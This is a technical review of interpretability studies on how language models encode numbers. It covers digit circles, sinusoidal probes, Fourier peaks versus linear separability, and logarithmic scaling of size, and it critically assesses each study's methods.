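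They trained their circular probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes read 91% of the numbers correctly in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. If errors were independent and equally common across the four digits, 91% would correspond to about 98% accuracy for each digit. In Mistral's best layer, the probes read all 200 numbers correctly.

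Other bases served as a control. Writing the same numbers in base 9 or base 13 gives the probes about as many points on about as many circles, but accuracy in most bases stayed below 20%, so the probes can't decode digits in just any base. Base 5 was an exception, with fairly high accuracy that was still well below that of base 10. The last digit in base 5 depends only on the last decimal digit, which may partly explain the higher accuracy.

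The result is more informative for Llama than for Mistral. Mistral's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, so its attention layers only need to copy the earlier digits to the last position. Llama has a single token for 375, so the model must have learned during training which digits that token contains.

The same probes worked on number words, which were not in their training data. In Llama's layer 14, they correctly decoded 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty". Levy and Geva chose this layer for its score, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

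Levy and Geva conclude that models represent numbers by their digits rather than as a single value. Their evidence for digits is good, but it doesn't rule out that models also represent size. For numbers below 1,000, the hundreds digit is a rough measure of size. Their plot of Llama's second layer also shows the numbers in order along half circles, which could come from activations that change smoothly with n, without any periodic feature. They acknowledge that a model may hold several redundant representations.

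They also tested whether the digit circles affect the output. For prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the two components that encode a digit, which should move that digit halfway round its circle. Editing the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and roughly half of the outputs were close to the intended number. A comparable edit with a linear probe succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

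The circles therefore influence the answer, but Levy and Geva made a drastic edit, multiplying the reversed components by 19, roughly the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. If the model read the digit only from this circle, reversing the components without scaling them should have been enough. They suggest that the model may also hold the digit in other forms, or that some information moves to other tokens before the third layer, where they made the edit.

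### Decoding exact numbers from embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues examined whether a number's embedding alone is enough to identify it exactly. They tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families.

An ordinary classifier is useless for this test. It learns separate weights for every possible answer, and with only one embedding per number it would have no training example for any number in the test set. The probe needs a rule that also covers numbers it has never seen, and the four probes in the study use different rules:

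- The linear probe predicts w·x + b and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
- The log-linear probe predicts exp(w·x + b) − 1 and rounds it in the same way.
- The binary probe describes each candidate number r by its binary digits.
- The sinusoidal probe describes each candidate by a fixed list of sines and cosines of r.

The binary and sinusoidal probes are classifiers. They reduce the embedding x to 100 weighted sums, W_in x, and a second matrix converts the candidate's description c(r) into 100 values as well. The candidate's score is

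score(r) = (W_out c(r)) · (W_in x)

and the highest score determines the prediction. Training changes the two matrices but never c(r), so the probe can compute a score for 42 without having seen its embedding.

Sines and cosines suit this design because, if the embedding for n contains cos(ωn) and sin(ωn) for several frequencies ω, the probe can score each candidate r with a sum of terms cos(ω(n − r)), which is highest at r = n. They suit the last step of modular addition in Nanda and colleagues' small transformer for the same reason.

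In cross-validation over 20 groups of numbers, the sinusoidal probe was more accurate than the other three, and in most models it identified almost every unseen number. Its accuracy was 0 on the random and shuffled embeddings used as controls.

The sinusoidal probe performed poorly only on OLMo 2 32B, and plots of that model's embeddings showed little of the wave pattern visible in the others. It still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so accurate arithmetic does not require clear waves in the input embeddings. The model might still form them in later layers, which this test did not cover.

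### What the sinusoidal probe shows about linear encoding

Kadlčík and colleagues write that their result contradicts the finding by Zhu, Dai and Sui that language models encode numbers linearly. The disagreement depends on what "linearly" means. The sinusoidal probe scores each candidate number with a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, then picks the candidate with the highest score, which is the only nonlinear step. Its success is therefore evidence that linear readouts of the embedding contain enough information to identify the number n. It doesn't show that the embedding varies in proportion to n, and the linear probe's poor results suggest that no single direction holds n precisely enough to recover it by rounding.

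A single direction could still encode n quite well even if a linear probe scored poorly on exact accuracy. On the numbers from 0 to 999, a probe with an R² of 0.999 would have a typical error of about 9 and would round to the correct number only about 4% of the time.

The comparison between the probes is also uneven. The linear and log-linear probes have one output and minimise squared error, while the sinusoidal probe uses 100 weighted sums and is trained directly to pick the right number. The binary probe is a better comparison because it is the same kind of classifier as the sinusoidal probe, but it represents each candidate with only ten binary digits, enough for numbers up to 999, which is less flexible than a long list of sines.

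The probe's accuracy shows that the embeddings are regular in a way that extends to unseen numbers, but it doesn't identify the periods. The printed formula for the fixed list of frequencies spaces them exponentially and doesn't single out periods of 2, 5 or 10, and training can combine the resulting waves into other patterns. A separate direction for each decimal digit could also contribute to the regularity, since sines and cosines can describe any function of a digit.

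### Misread numbers and arithmetic errors

If a model's arithmetic depends on the wave pattern, numbers whose embeddings deviate from it should cause more errors. Kadlčík and colleagues measured what share of each model's errors involved an input that the sinusoidal probe had decoded incorrectly. The share ranged from 0% for subtraction in Llama 3 8B to 41% for addition in OLMo 2 13B.

These shares mean little without a baseline. For example, if a probe misreads a fifth of all numbers, 36% of random pairs will contain at least one of them. For Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used inputs from 1 to 499, so only 4 could appear. It occurs in 0.4% of pairs but in 4.6% of the errors, about eleven times as often as expected. The subtractions used inputs from 1 to 999. The numbers 4, 977 and 999 occur in 0.6% of those pairs and in 0.39% of the errors, so they are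 not overrepresented. The link between misread embeddings and errors in this model therefore depends entirely on the number 4 in addition.

Kadlčík and colleagues also repaired the four embeddings. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the embeddings by gradient descent so that the probe would decode them correctly. In additions that had one of the four numbers as an input or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. In multiplications it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%.

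This is more direct evidence that the pattern matters, because the researchers changed the embeddings and measured the effect. They describe its scale as anecdotal, and they did not run a control that changed the embeddings by the same amount in another direction. Such a control would help show whether the improvement came from the wave pattern.

### Later layers and ordinary text

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended this work from embeddings to the layers above them in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*. They published a revised version, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, at the 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The revision introduced the probe with learned frequencies.

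The 2025 study first compares the embeddings of eight models using representational similarity analysis, which correlates the similarities between pairs of numbers in one model with those in another. Every pair of models agreed more closely on numbers than on randomly chosen tokens. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Low frequencies dominate in any smooth data, so some of this agreement would be likely even without periodic features.

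The researchers then gave six models prompts of the form x₁ + x₂ and tried to decode x₂ from every layer, using different values of x₂ for training and testing. The sinusoidal probe was again the most accurate. To test whether this holds outside arithmetic, they collected about 700,000 pieces of text from maths problems, dated documents, medical codes and recipes. They replaced the numbers with random ones, because some numbers are much more common than others in dates or recipes, and held out 100 numbers for testing. Accuracy exceeded 90% in most cases and 70% in all but three. Nearly all scores below 80% came from the first or last layer.

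Probes trained on these texts also worked on arithmetic prompts, while probes trained on arithmetic did noticeably worse on the texts. Researchers who want a probe for general use should therefore train it on varied text, even if they are mainly interested in arithmetic.

A probe trained on one layer usually worked well on nearby layers too. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a single probe on all layers but one, it reached 95–100% on the omitted layer, unless that layer was the first or last. They infer that the middle layers share one representation of numbers. They attribute most of this consistency to the residual stream, which carries a number's representation forward unless something overwrites it. But they found that probes transfer poorly between the embeddings and the middle layers, so the model must change the format early.

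High probe accuracy at the token for x₂ shows only that the model preserves one of its inputs. Evidence about computation requires probing for the answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, sinusoidal probes recovered the answers to additions and subtractions with almost perfect accuracy when the model went on to answer correctly. When the model answered wrongly, a probe in at least one layer still recovered the correct answer for 56.8% of the errors in subtraction, 26.3% in multiplication and 94.4% in division.

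Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the model often reaches the correct result, which a later layer then overrides. But accepting a success in any layer is a generous criterion, because a probe whose output varies from layer to layer has many chances to hit the right number, especially if the answers come from a narrow range. Counting how often the probes produce some other plausible number would give a baseline.

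Štefánik and colleagues also removed the three layers that seemed to cause the most errors, one at a time. In division, each removal eliminated 27% to 64% of the errors. In multiplication, only one removal helped, raising accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. This supports the idea that some layers do harm, although they caution that very few correct results appear in the lower layers, which limits the method's usefulness.

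### Numbers with several tokens

Numbers above 999 span several tokens in these models, so a model has to combine the tokens to use the whole number. Štefánik and colleagues placed numbers of two to six tokens in BBC news articles and tried to read every token of each number from the activation at its last token. In the smallest Llama model, the sinusoidal probe recovered the token just before the last with 99% accuracy. Its accuracy declined quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

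In an 18-digit number, the piece five before the last contains the first three digits, which largely determine the number's size. A sinusoidal probe at the last token would read the end of such a number well but miss these first digits. The model may still encode them at their own token, or at the last token in a form that this probe can't read.

### Days, months and characters in a line

Circular features also occur for quantities that are not written as numbers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) searches for features that need more than one dimension, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a small number of active features. It found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to count forward through days and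 months. Because there are only seven days, a good fit from an ordinary probe would not be evidence of a circle.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circular representation of weekdays. One experiment uses 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of certainty about two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and records the activation of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each sentence. If the circle works as a continuous scale, the activation should move along the arc between the two days as the certainty shifts. If each day has its own direction, like the spokes of a wheel, a mixture of two days should fall inside the circle.

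Models can also track how many characters have passed since the last line break, which helps them predict the next break in text with a fixed line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, described this count in an Anthropic model, and T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in open models, using text with 150-character lines. Linear probes for the count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. When T-Tech averaged Llama's activations for each count, three dimensions explained 97.1% of the variance between the averages, which formed a helix with a period of about 155 characters. This period is close to the line length, so the helix completes only about one turn over the whole range. Activations that vary smoothly with the count could produce that shape without a periodic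 feature. Repeating the test with several line widths would show whether the period always follows the range.

Averaging also hides how much individual activations vary. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a fixed helix explained only 18% of the variance in a base model's individual activations for counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix's directions had little effect on line breaks within the usual range of widths, but errors increased as the lines got longer.

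## Why a peak in the Fourier spectrum is not enough

A wave can produce a tall peak in the Fourier spectrum of number embeddings and still be too faint for a probe to read from any single number, because the Fourier transform combines many embeddings. Suppose one direction of the embeddings holds 0.2·cos(2πn/10) for the numbers 0 to 999, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The power (squared strength) at period 10 would be about 11 times the power at neighbouring periods, because the wave adds up over 1,000 numbers while most of the noise cancels. A probe has to read one number at a time, and its R² along this direction would be about 0.02.

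Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appeared in Mamba, a language model without attention, and in the fixed word vectors of GloVe and fastText. The models they trained themselves on ordinary text all developed the peaks, but a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from only some of them.

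### Power and scatter

Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1, with N a multiple of T. The Fourier transform at a frequency of ν cycles per step is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n)·exp(−2πiνn)

The complex exponential combines the cosine and sine sums into one expression. The total power at the harmonics of T is

Φ_T = ‖F_(1/T)‖² + ‖F_(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F_((T−1)/T)‖²

Now group the numbers by their remainder r after division by T, and let μ_r be the mean embedding of each group and μ the overall mean. Two matrices describe how the embeddings spread out:

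- S_B, the scatter between classes, is the average of (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ over the T classes.
- S_W, the scatter within classes, is the average of (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ over all N numbers.

The total variance in S_B is the variance between class means, which equals Φ_T/N, as noted earlier. The total variance in S_W is the power at all other nonzero frequencies, divided by N. The spectrum therefore determines both totals but contains no information about directions. A linear probe needs directions in which the class means are far apart and the numbers within each class are close together.

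Fu and colleagues prove that no linear probe can classify n mod T better than chance if Φ_T is zero. They also prove that the best linear classifier may be arbitrarily close to chance when Φ_T is positive, however large it is.

The first half is slightly too strong as worded. If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0, the even and odd numbers both have a mean embedding of 0, so Φ₂ is zero. Yet the rule "even if above 0.5, otherwise odd" classifies three of the four numbers correctly. Least squares and logistic regression would both give the embedding a weight of 0 and do no better than chance, so the result holds for the probes that researchers normally fit.

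### Power without separable classes

The proof of the second half gives each number a single coordinate,

e(n) = A·r + B·m

where m is the number of complete blocks of T before n, so that n = mT + r. For T = 3, A = 1 and the numbers 0 to 8, the embeddings fall in this order along the line:

| | Numbers in order | Their remainders |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
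| B = 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 |

At B = 0.1, two boundaries separate the classes perfectly. At B = 3, the embedding is n and the classes interleave. A linear classifier gives each class a score that is linear in e(n). With three classes, the highest-scoring class can change at most twice as e(n) increases, so the classifier divides the numbers into at most three intervals. The best such classifier labels five of the nine numbers correctly. For the numbers 0 to 998, it labels at most 335 correctly, or 33.5%.

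Φ₃ is 6 for both values of B, because the block term has the same average in every class. This works only if the two terms share one direction. If A and B were vectors on independent axes, as Fu and colleagues' summary of the paper describes them, a probe could ignore the block term and read the remainder exactly.

Fu and colleagues consider only classification. The following calculation, which is not theirs, gives the effect on a regression with cos(2πn/T) as its target. Let K = N/T be the number of blocks, with T at least 3. The covariance of e(n) and the cosine is −A/2 for every B, the variance of the cosine is 1/2, and the variance of e(n) is [A²(T² − 1) + B²(K² − 1)]/12. Together they give

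R² = 6A² / [A²(T² − 1) + B²(K² − 1)]

For the sine, this result is multiplied by cot²(π/T). The table uses the values from an illustration in the paper, T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 5.

| | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ₁₀ | 206,250 | 206,250 |
| Best linear classifier | about 100% | about 11% |
| R² for the sine | 0.57 | 0.0001 |
| R² for the cosine | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| Power at period 10 relative to neighbouring periods | 2.8 million | 2.6 |

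When B is large, both the regressions and the classifier fail. The cosine regression scores only 0.06 even when the classes separate perfectly, because the ten classes lie in order along a line instead of on a circle, and a straight line from 0 to 9 fits one cycle of a cosine poorly.

The last row shows a limit of the theorem, which concerns total power. The same total power can form a very large peak or barely stand out from its surroundings. The proof also requires B to exceed (T − 1)A. At T = 10, this keeps the power at period 10 below 1.24 times the level of its neighbours, which few people would call a peak. So the theorem alone doesn't show that a prominent peak can occur without separable classes. The noisy wave at the start of this section shows that it can, and Fu and colleagues found a trained network that has such a peak without separable classes.

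### Four architectures, one training text

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared a Transformer, two modern recurrent networks (Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2) and an older one, an LSTM. They also compared two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training.

To compare different values of T, they corrected the probes' accuracy for chance:

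κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. For T = 10, the scores in per cent were:

| Model | Muon optimiser | AdamW optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not tested | near 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but it had no direction with a high ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Its highest ratio was about a hundredth of the Transformer's.

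Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four didn't help, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ to 39 for T = 10 and to 85 for T = 2. The connections also made the within-class scatter more even, reducing the ratio of its largest to smallest variance over all directions from 8,569 to 1,048. The LSTM had 232 million parameters and the Transformer had 320 million, but their embedding tables were the same size.

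### Peaks in the token frequencies

Peaks at the same periods appear even without a model. Fu and colleagues found them by counting how often each number token occurs in text and taking the Fourier transform of the counts. The spectrum of the LSTM's embeddings closely resembled this one, which suggests that the embeddings held little information about numbers beyond how often they occur.

Round numbers are a likely cause of a peak at period 10. If multiples of 10 are more common than the numbers around them, the counts jump at every tenth entry, which produces power at period 10 and its harmonics. If some direction in the embedding encodes how often a token occurs, the embedding has power at the same periods. That direction could help a probe distinguish 40 from 43, but not 43 from 47. A probe that could only separate multiples of 10 from other numbers would predict the last digit correctly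 at most 20% of the time, a κ of 11.

To find out what produces separable classes, the researchers changed what the Transformer could learn from its training text. In one experiment, they replaced each document's numbers with numbers that appear consecutively elsewhere in the corpus, which preserves typical number sequences but breaks their link to the surrounding words. In another, they drew each number at random according to its overall frequency. They also trained on unchanged text while limiting how many tokens, or how many numbers, the model could see together.

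| Condition | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original training | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from elsewhere | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | chance |

The Fourier peaks remained after every change, but separability depended on both the surrounding words and other numbers nearby. Neither alone was enough to reach the original score. When the researchers fine-tuned two of these models on six- and nine-digit addition, the original learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. Separable classes may have helped, but the model trained on random numbers had also missed everything else that text can teach about numbers.

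### Training on addition alone

Ordinary text isn't the only source of separable classes. Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers from random weights on nothing but additions, using three-digit tokens. A nine-digit number takes up three tokens, and each token of the answer is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000

For example, 700 + 600 gives the token 300 and a carry of 1. Predicting each output token is therefore a modular addition problem, for which waves whose periods divide 1,000 are useful. These models also used the same matrix for their embeddings and output scores, so learning to predict the output shaped the embeddings directly. With either optimiser, κ was almost perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10.

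When two numbers and their sum are all at most 999, the addition never wraps around, so the same list of sums would be correct modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. Each number is one token. In this setting, κ stayed near chance. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 10. With AdamW, one run learned to solve unseen sums, but another with different random starting weights did not. This may explain why GPT-2-XL had no peaks when other researchers trained it on addition from random weights, since every number in that task was also a single token.

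In a further test, only the tokenizer changed. Models learned separable classes on six-digit additions when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it kept most numbers as single tokens.

Class separability also depended on the number base. Training on six-digit numbers in base 15 produced separable classes for T = 3, 5 and 15. Training in base 16 produced no separable classes, though the spectrum had peaks at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues point out that addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way.

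That explanation seems incomplete. The prime 113 has no such factors either, yet Nanda and colleagues' small transformer still used sines and cosines to add modulo 113. The base-16 models may also have had useful waves at frequencies that the remainder probes did not cover.

### Circles from word statistics

Sines and cosines can also arise from how often words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this for word embeddings. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their individual probabilities. Word-embedding methods approximately learn the strongest patterns in the matrix

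M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (Pᵢ·Pⱼ))

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. For two months, the entry depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. A matrix whose entries depend only on distance around a cycle has sines and cosines as its principal components, by the same algebra that makes waves appear in smooth activations. The one-cycle sine and cosine are the strongest, and together they form a circle.

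Karkada and colleagues also calculated the amplitude of each wave. They found that the entries for months and years decline roughly as exp(−Δ/σ) with the distance Δ. The amplitude of a wave cos(kx) is then proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²), so shorter waves have smaller amplitudes. In sequences with two ends, such as historical years, the waves needn't complete a whole number of cycles over the range. The first wave completes between half a cycle and a full cycle, depending on σ. The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

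When Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if months never occurred together in the data, the embeddings still formed a circle in the correct order. They left "May" out when computing the components because it has other meanings. Words such as "ski" occur more often with winter months, and the embeddings can recover the calendar from these associations, even with only ten strongly seasonal words.

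These results make a good linear probe for position in a sequence harder to interpret. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover position from the waves alone, because a sum of sines can approximate a straight line. Sines that complete one, two and three cycles over a range explain 83% of the variance in position. A linear probe can therefore decode the year from a model's activations even if no direction in them is devoted to the year.

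The exponential decline explains long waves, and therefore smooth curves through years or numbers. It doesn't predict a peak at period 10, which would require a statistic that rises again every ten steps. Tokenization can also produce short periods. Gemma 2 2B's tokenizer splits years into single digits, and the model's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because these years share their last two digits.

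### Earlier findings in this light

Peaks in the Fourier spectrum of number embeddings are now poor evidence that pretraining has taught a model anything about arithmetic. Shared peaks are equally poor evidence that different models represent numbers alike, since models trained on similar text would inherit similar peaks. The earlier finding that eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies is therefore weaker evidence that they represent numbers alike. Testing whether representations are interchangeable is stricter, because models with matching spectra can still fail. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report that number representations from different model families are interchangeable in a wide range of experiments.

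Probes that predict unseen numbers don't depend on the spectrum, so the success of sinusoidal and digit probes on held-out values is unaffected. Fu and colleagues also tested eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and κ for T = 10 was at least 99.4 in all of them. Their doubts are therefore about whether peaks imply separable classes, and large language models may still have both. In Llama 3 8B, κ was 99.8 even for T = 3, which isn't among the periods with prominent peaks. A normal probe can succeed only if there is some power at period 3, but evidently it doesn't take much.

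Results from interventions also hold up. Filtering frequencies out of GPT-2-XL's layers made its additions fail in characteristic ways, and a wave that merely reflected token frequency would be unlikely to have that effect. The interventions in *Arithmetic in the Wild* also distinguish a circle that exists from waves that the model uses. Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months at the token for the month, but to find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 and later converts 14 to February. Probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, trained on ordinary additions, could steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers had to scale the waves up tenfold, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override the computation in later layers.

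## Logarithmic encoding of size in pretrained language models

Sines and cosines with short periods identify a number's last digits but carry almost no information about whether it is closer to 50 or 5,000. Language models also seem to represent size more directly, and researchers disagree about whether the scale is linear or logarithmic.

The evidence for linear and compressed encodings of number size conflicts less than it seems to. In the main study cited for a linear scale, Zhu and colleagues trained all their probes to predict log₂ n, and later studies that directly compared the two scales favoured a compressed one. It is less clear whether the activations follow log n itself or something correlated with it, such as digit count, and whether models use this encoding.

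### A linear probe with a logarithmic target

Zhu and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B to add two numbers. They fitted ridge probes for each input number at its last digit and for the model's own answer at the end of the prompt. R² on held-out examples was high at every layer and dropped slightly in the late ones. Probes could also recover the two inputs from any later token, although less precisely from the last one.

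To test whether the encoding was linear, they trained a second kind of probe with a hidden layer of 256 nonlinear units. It did not clearly outperform the linear probe, so they concluded that models encode number values linearly or nearly linearly. Supporters of a logarithmic scale would expect the same result with log₂ n as the target.

The high scores are evidence against a purely linear scale. If the activations held only n, and the values were uniform within each digit length, a linear probe for log₂ n could reach an R² of only about 0.30 on these data. A nonlinear probe could then do better by learning the logarithm, though 100 and 1,000 would be hard to tell apart on a scale that runs to 10 billion. But the scores don't establish a logarithmic scale, since digit count alone could give an R² of 0.99.

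The interventions in the study suggest that addition relies on digits. In one example, Mistral correctly added 5678 and 1234 to get 6912. The researchers then replaced activations at layer 8 with those from a prompt in which the first number was 9999. Replacing them at all four digits changed the answer to 11233, the sum of 9999 and 1234. Replacing only the activation at the last digit changed it to 6913, the sum of 5679 and 1234. A probe can read the size of the whole first number from the activation at its last digit, so if addition used that size, the answer should have moved much closer to 11233.

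In another intervention, the researchers tried to increase Mistral's answers by adding a vector along the probe's direction at layers 14 to 19. The model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases, far more often than with a baseline that only rescaled the activation. Any larger number counted as a success, so the result doesn't show whether the scale is logarithmic or linear. The size of the change would show this, because a fixed step along a logarithmic direction should multiply the answer by a constant factor, while a fixed step along a linear one should add a constant amount.

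### Spacing without a target

A probe for log n may find a logarithm that accounts for little of the activation. *Number Representations in LLMs* avoids this problem by using principal component analysis, which needs no target. The numbers came from groups around powers of ten, such as 981 to 1,020. Each prompt contained three examples of the form "a=a" and ended in "x=", and the researchers recorded the activation at the final equals sign. They kept only numbers that the model repeated correctly, and reported the layer where the first component explained the most variance.

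They then averaged the positions of the numbers in each group and measured how the gap between neighbouring groups changed. The ratio of each gap to the one before is 10 on a linear scale, 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10^β for a power law n^β. The table also includes partial least squares fitted to n, and a control with random letter strings in place of numbers. "Order" is the rank correlation between position and size or, for the letter strings, between position and a value based on string length.

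| Model | Order, numbers | Gap ratio | Gap ratio, partial least squares | Order, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.57 |

All the ratios from principal component analysis are far closer to 1 than to 10, though the one for Llama 3.1 8B means little because its numbers were barely in order. Partial least squares favours even spacing in n, but its ratio was still well below 10 in every model except Mistral, where the estimate was very uncertain (±8.28).

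The numbers used make a logarithm hard to distinguish from digit count. Numbers around 1,000 have on average one more digit than numbers around 100, so a model that stored only digit count would also produce equal gaps and a ratio of 1. The letter control tests whether letter strings also line up by length. In GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 they did not line up well, which suggests that the number line reflects more than length, but in Pythia and Mistral they lined up almost as well as numbers did.

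The order was also weaker when Llama 3.1 8B had to recall a number instead of repeating it. Partial least squares gave a rank correlation of 0.84 for the birth years of celebrities and 0.63 for the populations of cities and countries.

### Two notations and ordinary text

Yuchi and colleagues probed seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for log₂ of numbers written as ordinary decimals and in scientific notation. In scientific notation, numbers of very different sizes can have the same number of characters, as 5.7 × 10² and 5.7 × 10⁸ do. A probe trained on both notations in Mistral 7B reached an R² above 0.998 on held-out data, which digit count alone could not produce.

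A probe trained only on decimals scored just 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. The researchers attribute this to training each probe on only one kind of data, which left its weights underdetermined. The model might also store size in partly different directions for the two notations, and a probe trained on both could combine them.

Scores are much lower in natural text. Mistral's probe had an R² of 0.51 on scientific papers, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest this may reflect the many roles that numbers play there. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) obtained similar scores on web text, with an R² of 0.54 and 0.55 for two Gemma 2 models and 0.69 for Qwen3 4B. Their probes predicted log₁₀ n rounded down, which for whole numbers is one less than the digit count. R² was above 0.93 on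 the training data, so the probes overfitted heavily.

Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations for each of the nine sizes and found no clear number line. It took four or five dimensions to account for 90% of the variance among the averages, and the sizes did not appear in order. A neat logarithmic line may therefore depend on short, uniform prompts that mention little besides a number.

### What probes recover and what models answer

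Yuchi and colleagues also asked the models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A linear classifier fitted at the end of the prompt picked the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases, while the models' own answers were correct in only 50% to 70%. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no errors.

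The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on the task, while the models saw only one worked example. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, which closed most of the gap. Adding the classifier's loss to the fine-tuning objective raised the average to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 8B Instruct became slightly worse.

The models also appear to hold more precise information about size than the size probes recover. Comparisons of the probes' predicted sizes were unreliable when the two numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on such close pairs. The extra precision could come from digit features.

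### A preregistered comparison of scales

Cacioli, an independent researcher, compared the scales directly and registered his hypotheses and success criteria before collecting data. His main models were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. He placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity", and averaged the five activations at each layer. He then fitted the linear, logarithmic and power-law formulas to the 325 distances between the 26 averages.

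Cacioli also used representational similarity analysis, ranking the 325 distances and correlating the ranks with those each scale predicts. The distances aren't independent, because each number takes part in 25 of them, so his significance test shuffled the numbers instead of the individual distances.

| Llama's best layers | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the fitted distances | 0.83–0.88 | 0.14–0.32 |
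| Rank correlation | 0.93–0.96 | 0.51–0.69 |

The rank correlation is the more convincing measure. If activations could move only a limited distance apart, the largest distances would level off, which would worsen a straight-line fit even on a linear scale but would not change the order of the distances.

The logarithmic scale fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the second half of both models. A version of Llama without instruction tuning gave almost the same result, so the pattern comes from pretraining. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which Cacioli added after registration, the logarithmic scale also fit better at every layer tested, but its R² was only about 0.54 in most layers.

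He repeated the analysis with 19 durations from a second to a year and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. The linear scale never fitted best. For durations in Llama, a power law fitted better than a logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers.

Digit count explained much less of the distances than log n did. Frequency is also a less likely explanation, since distances between the frequency-matched nouns correlated at 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning but only 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency. However, frequency could still matter more for numbers than for nouns.

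### Jumps at 10 and 100

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that digit count matters more than the earlier study suggested. Cacioli tested six models on the numbers from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130. He compared a purely logarithmic distance with one that added a constant whenever two numbers had different digit counts. Adding the constant improved the fit in all six models, at every layer he had designated for the test. A similar constant at 15, where digit count doesn't change, made the fit worse.

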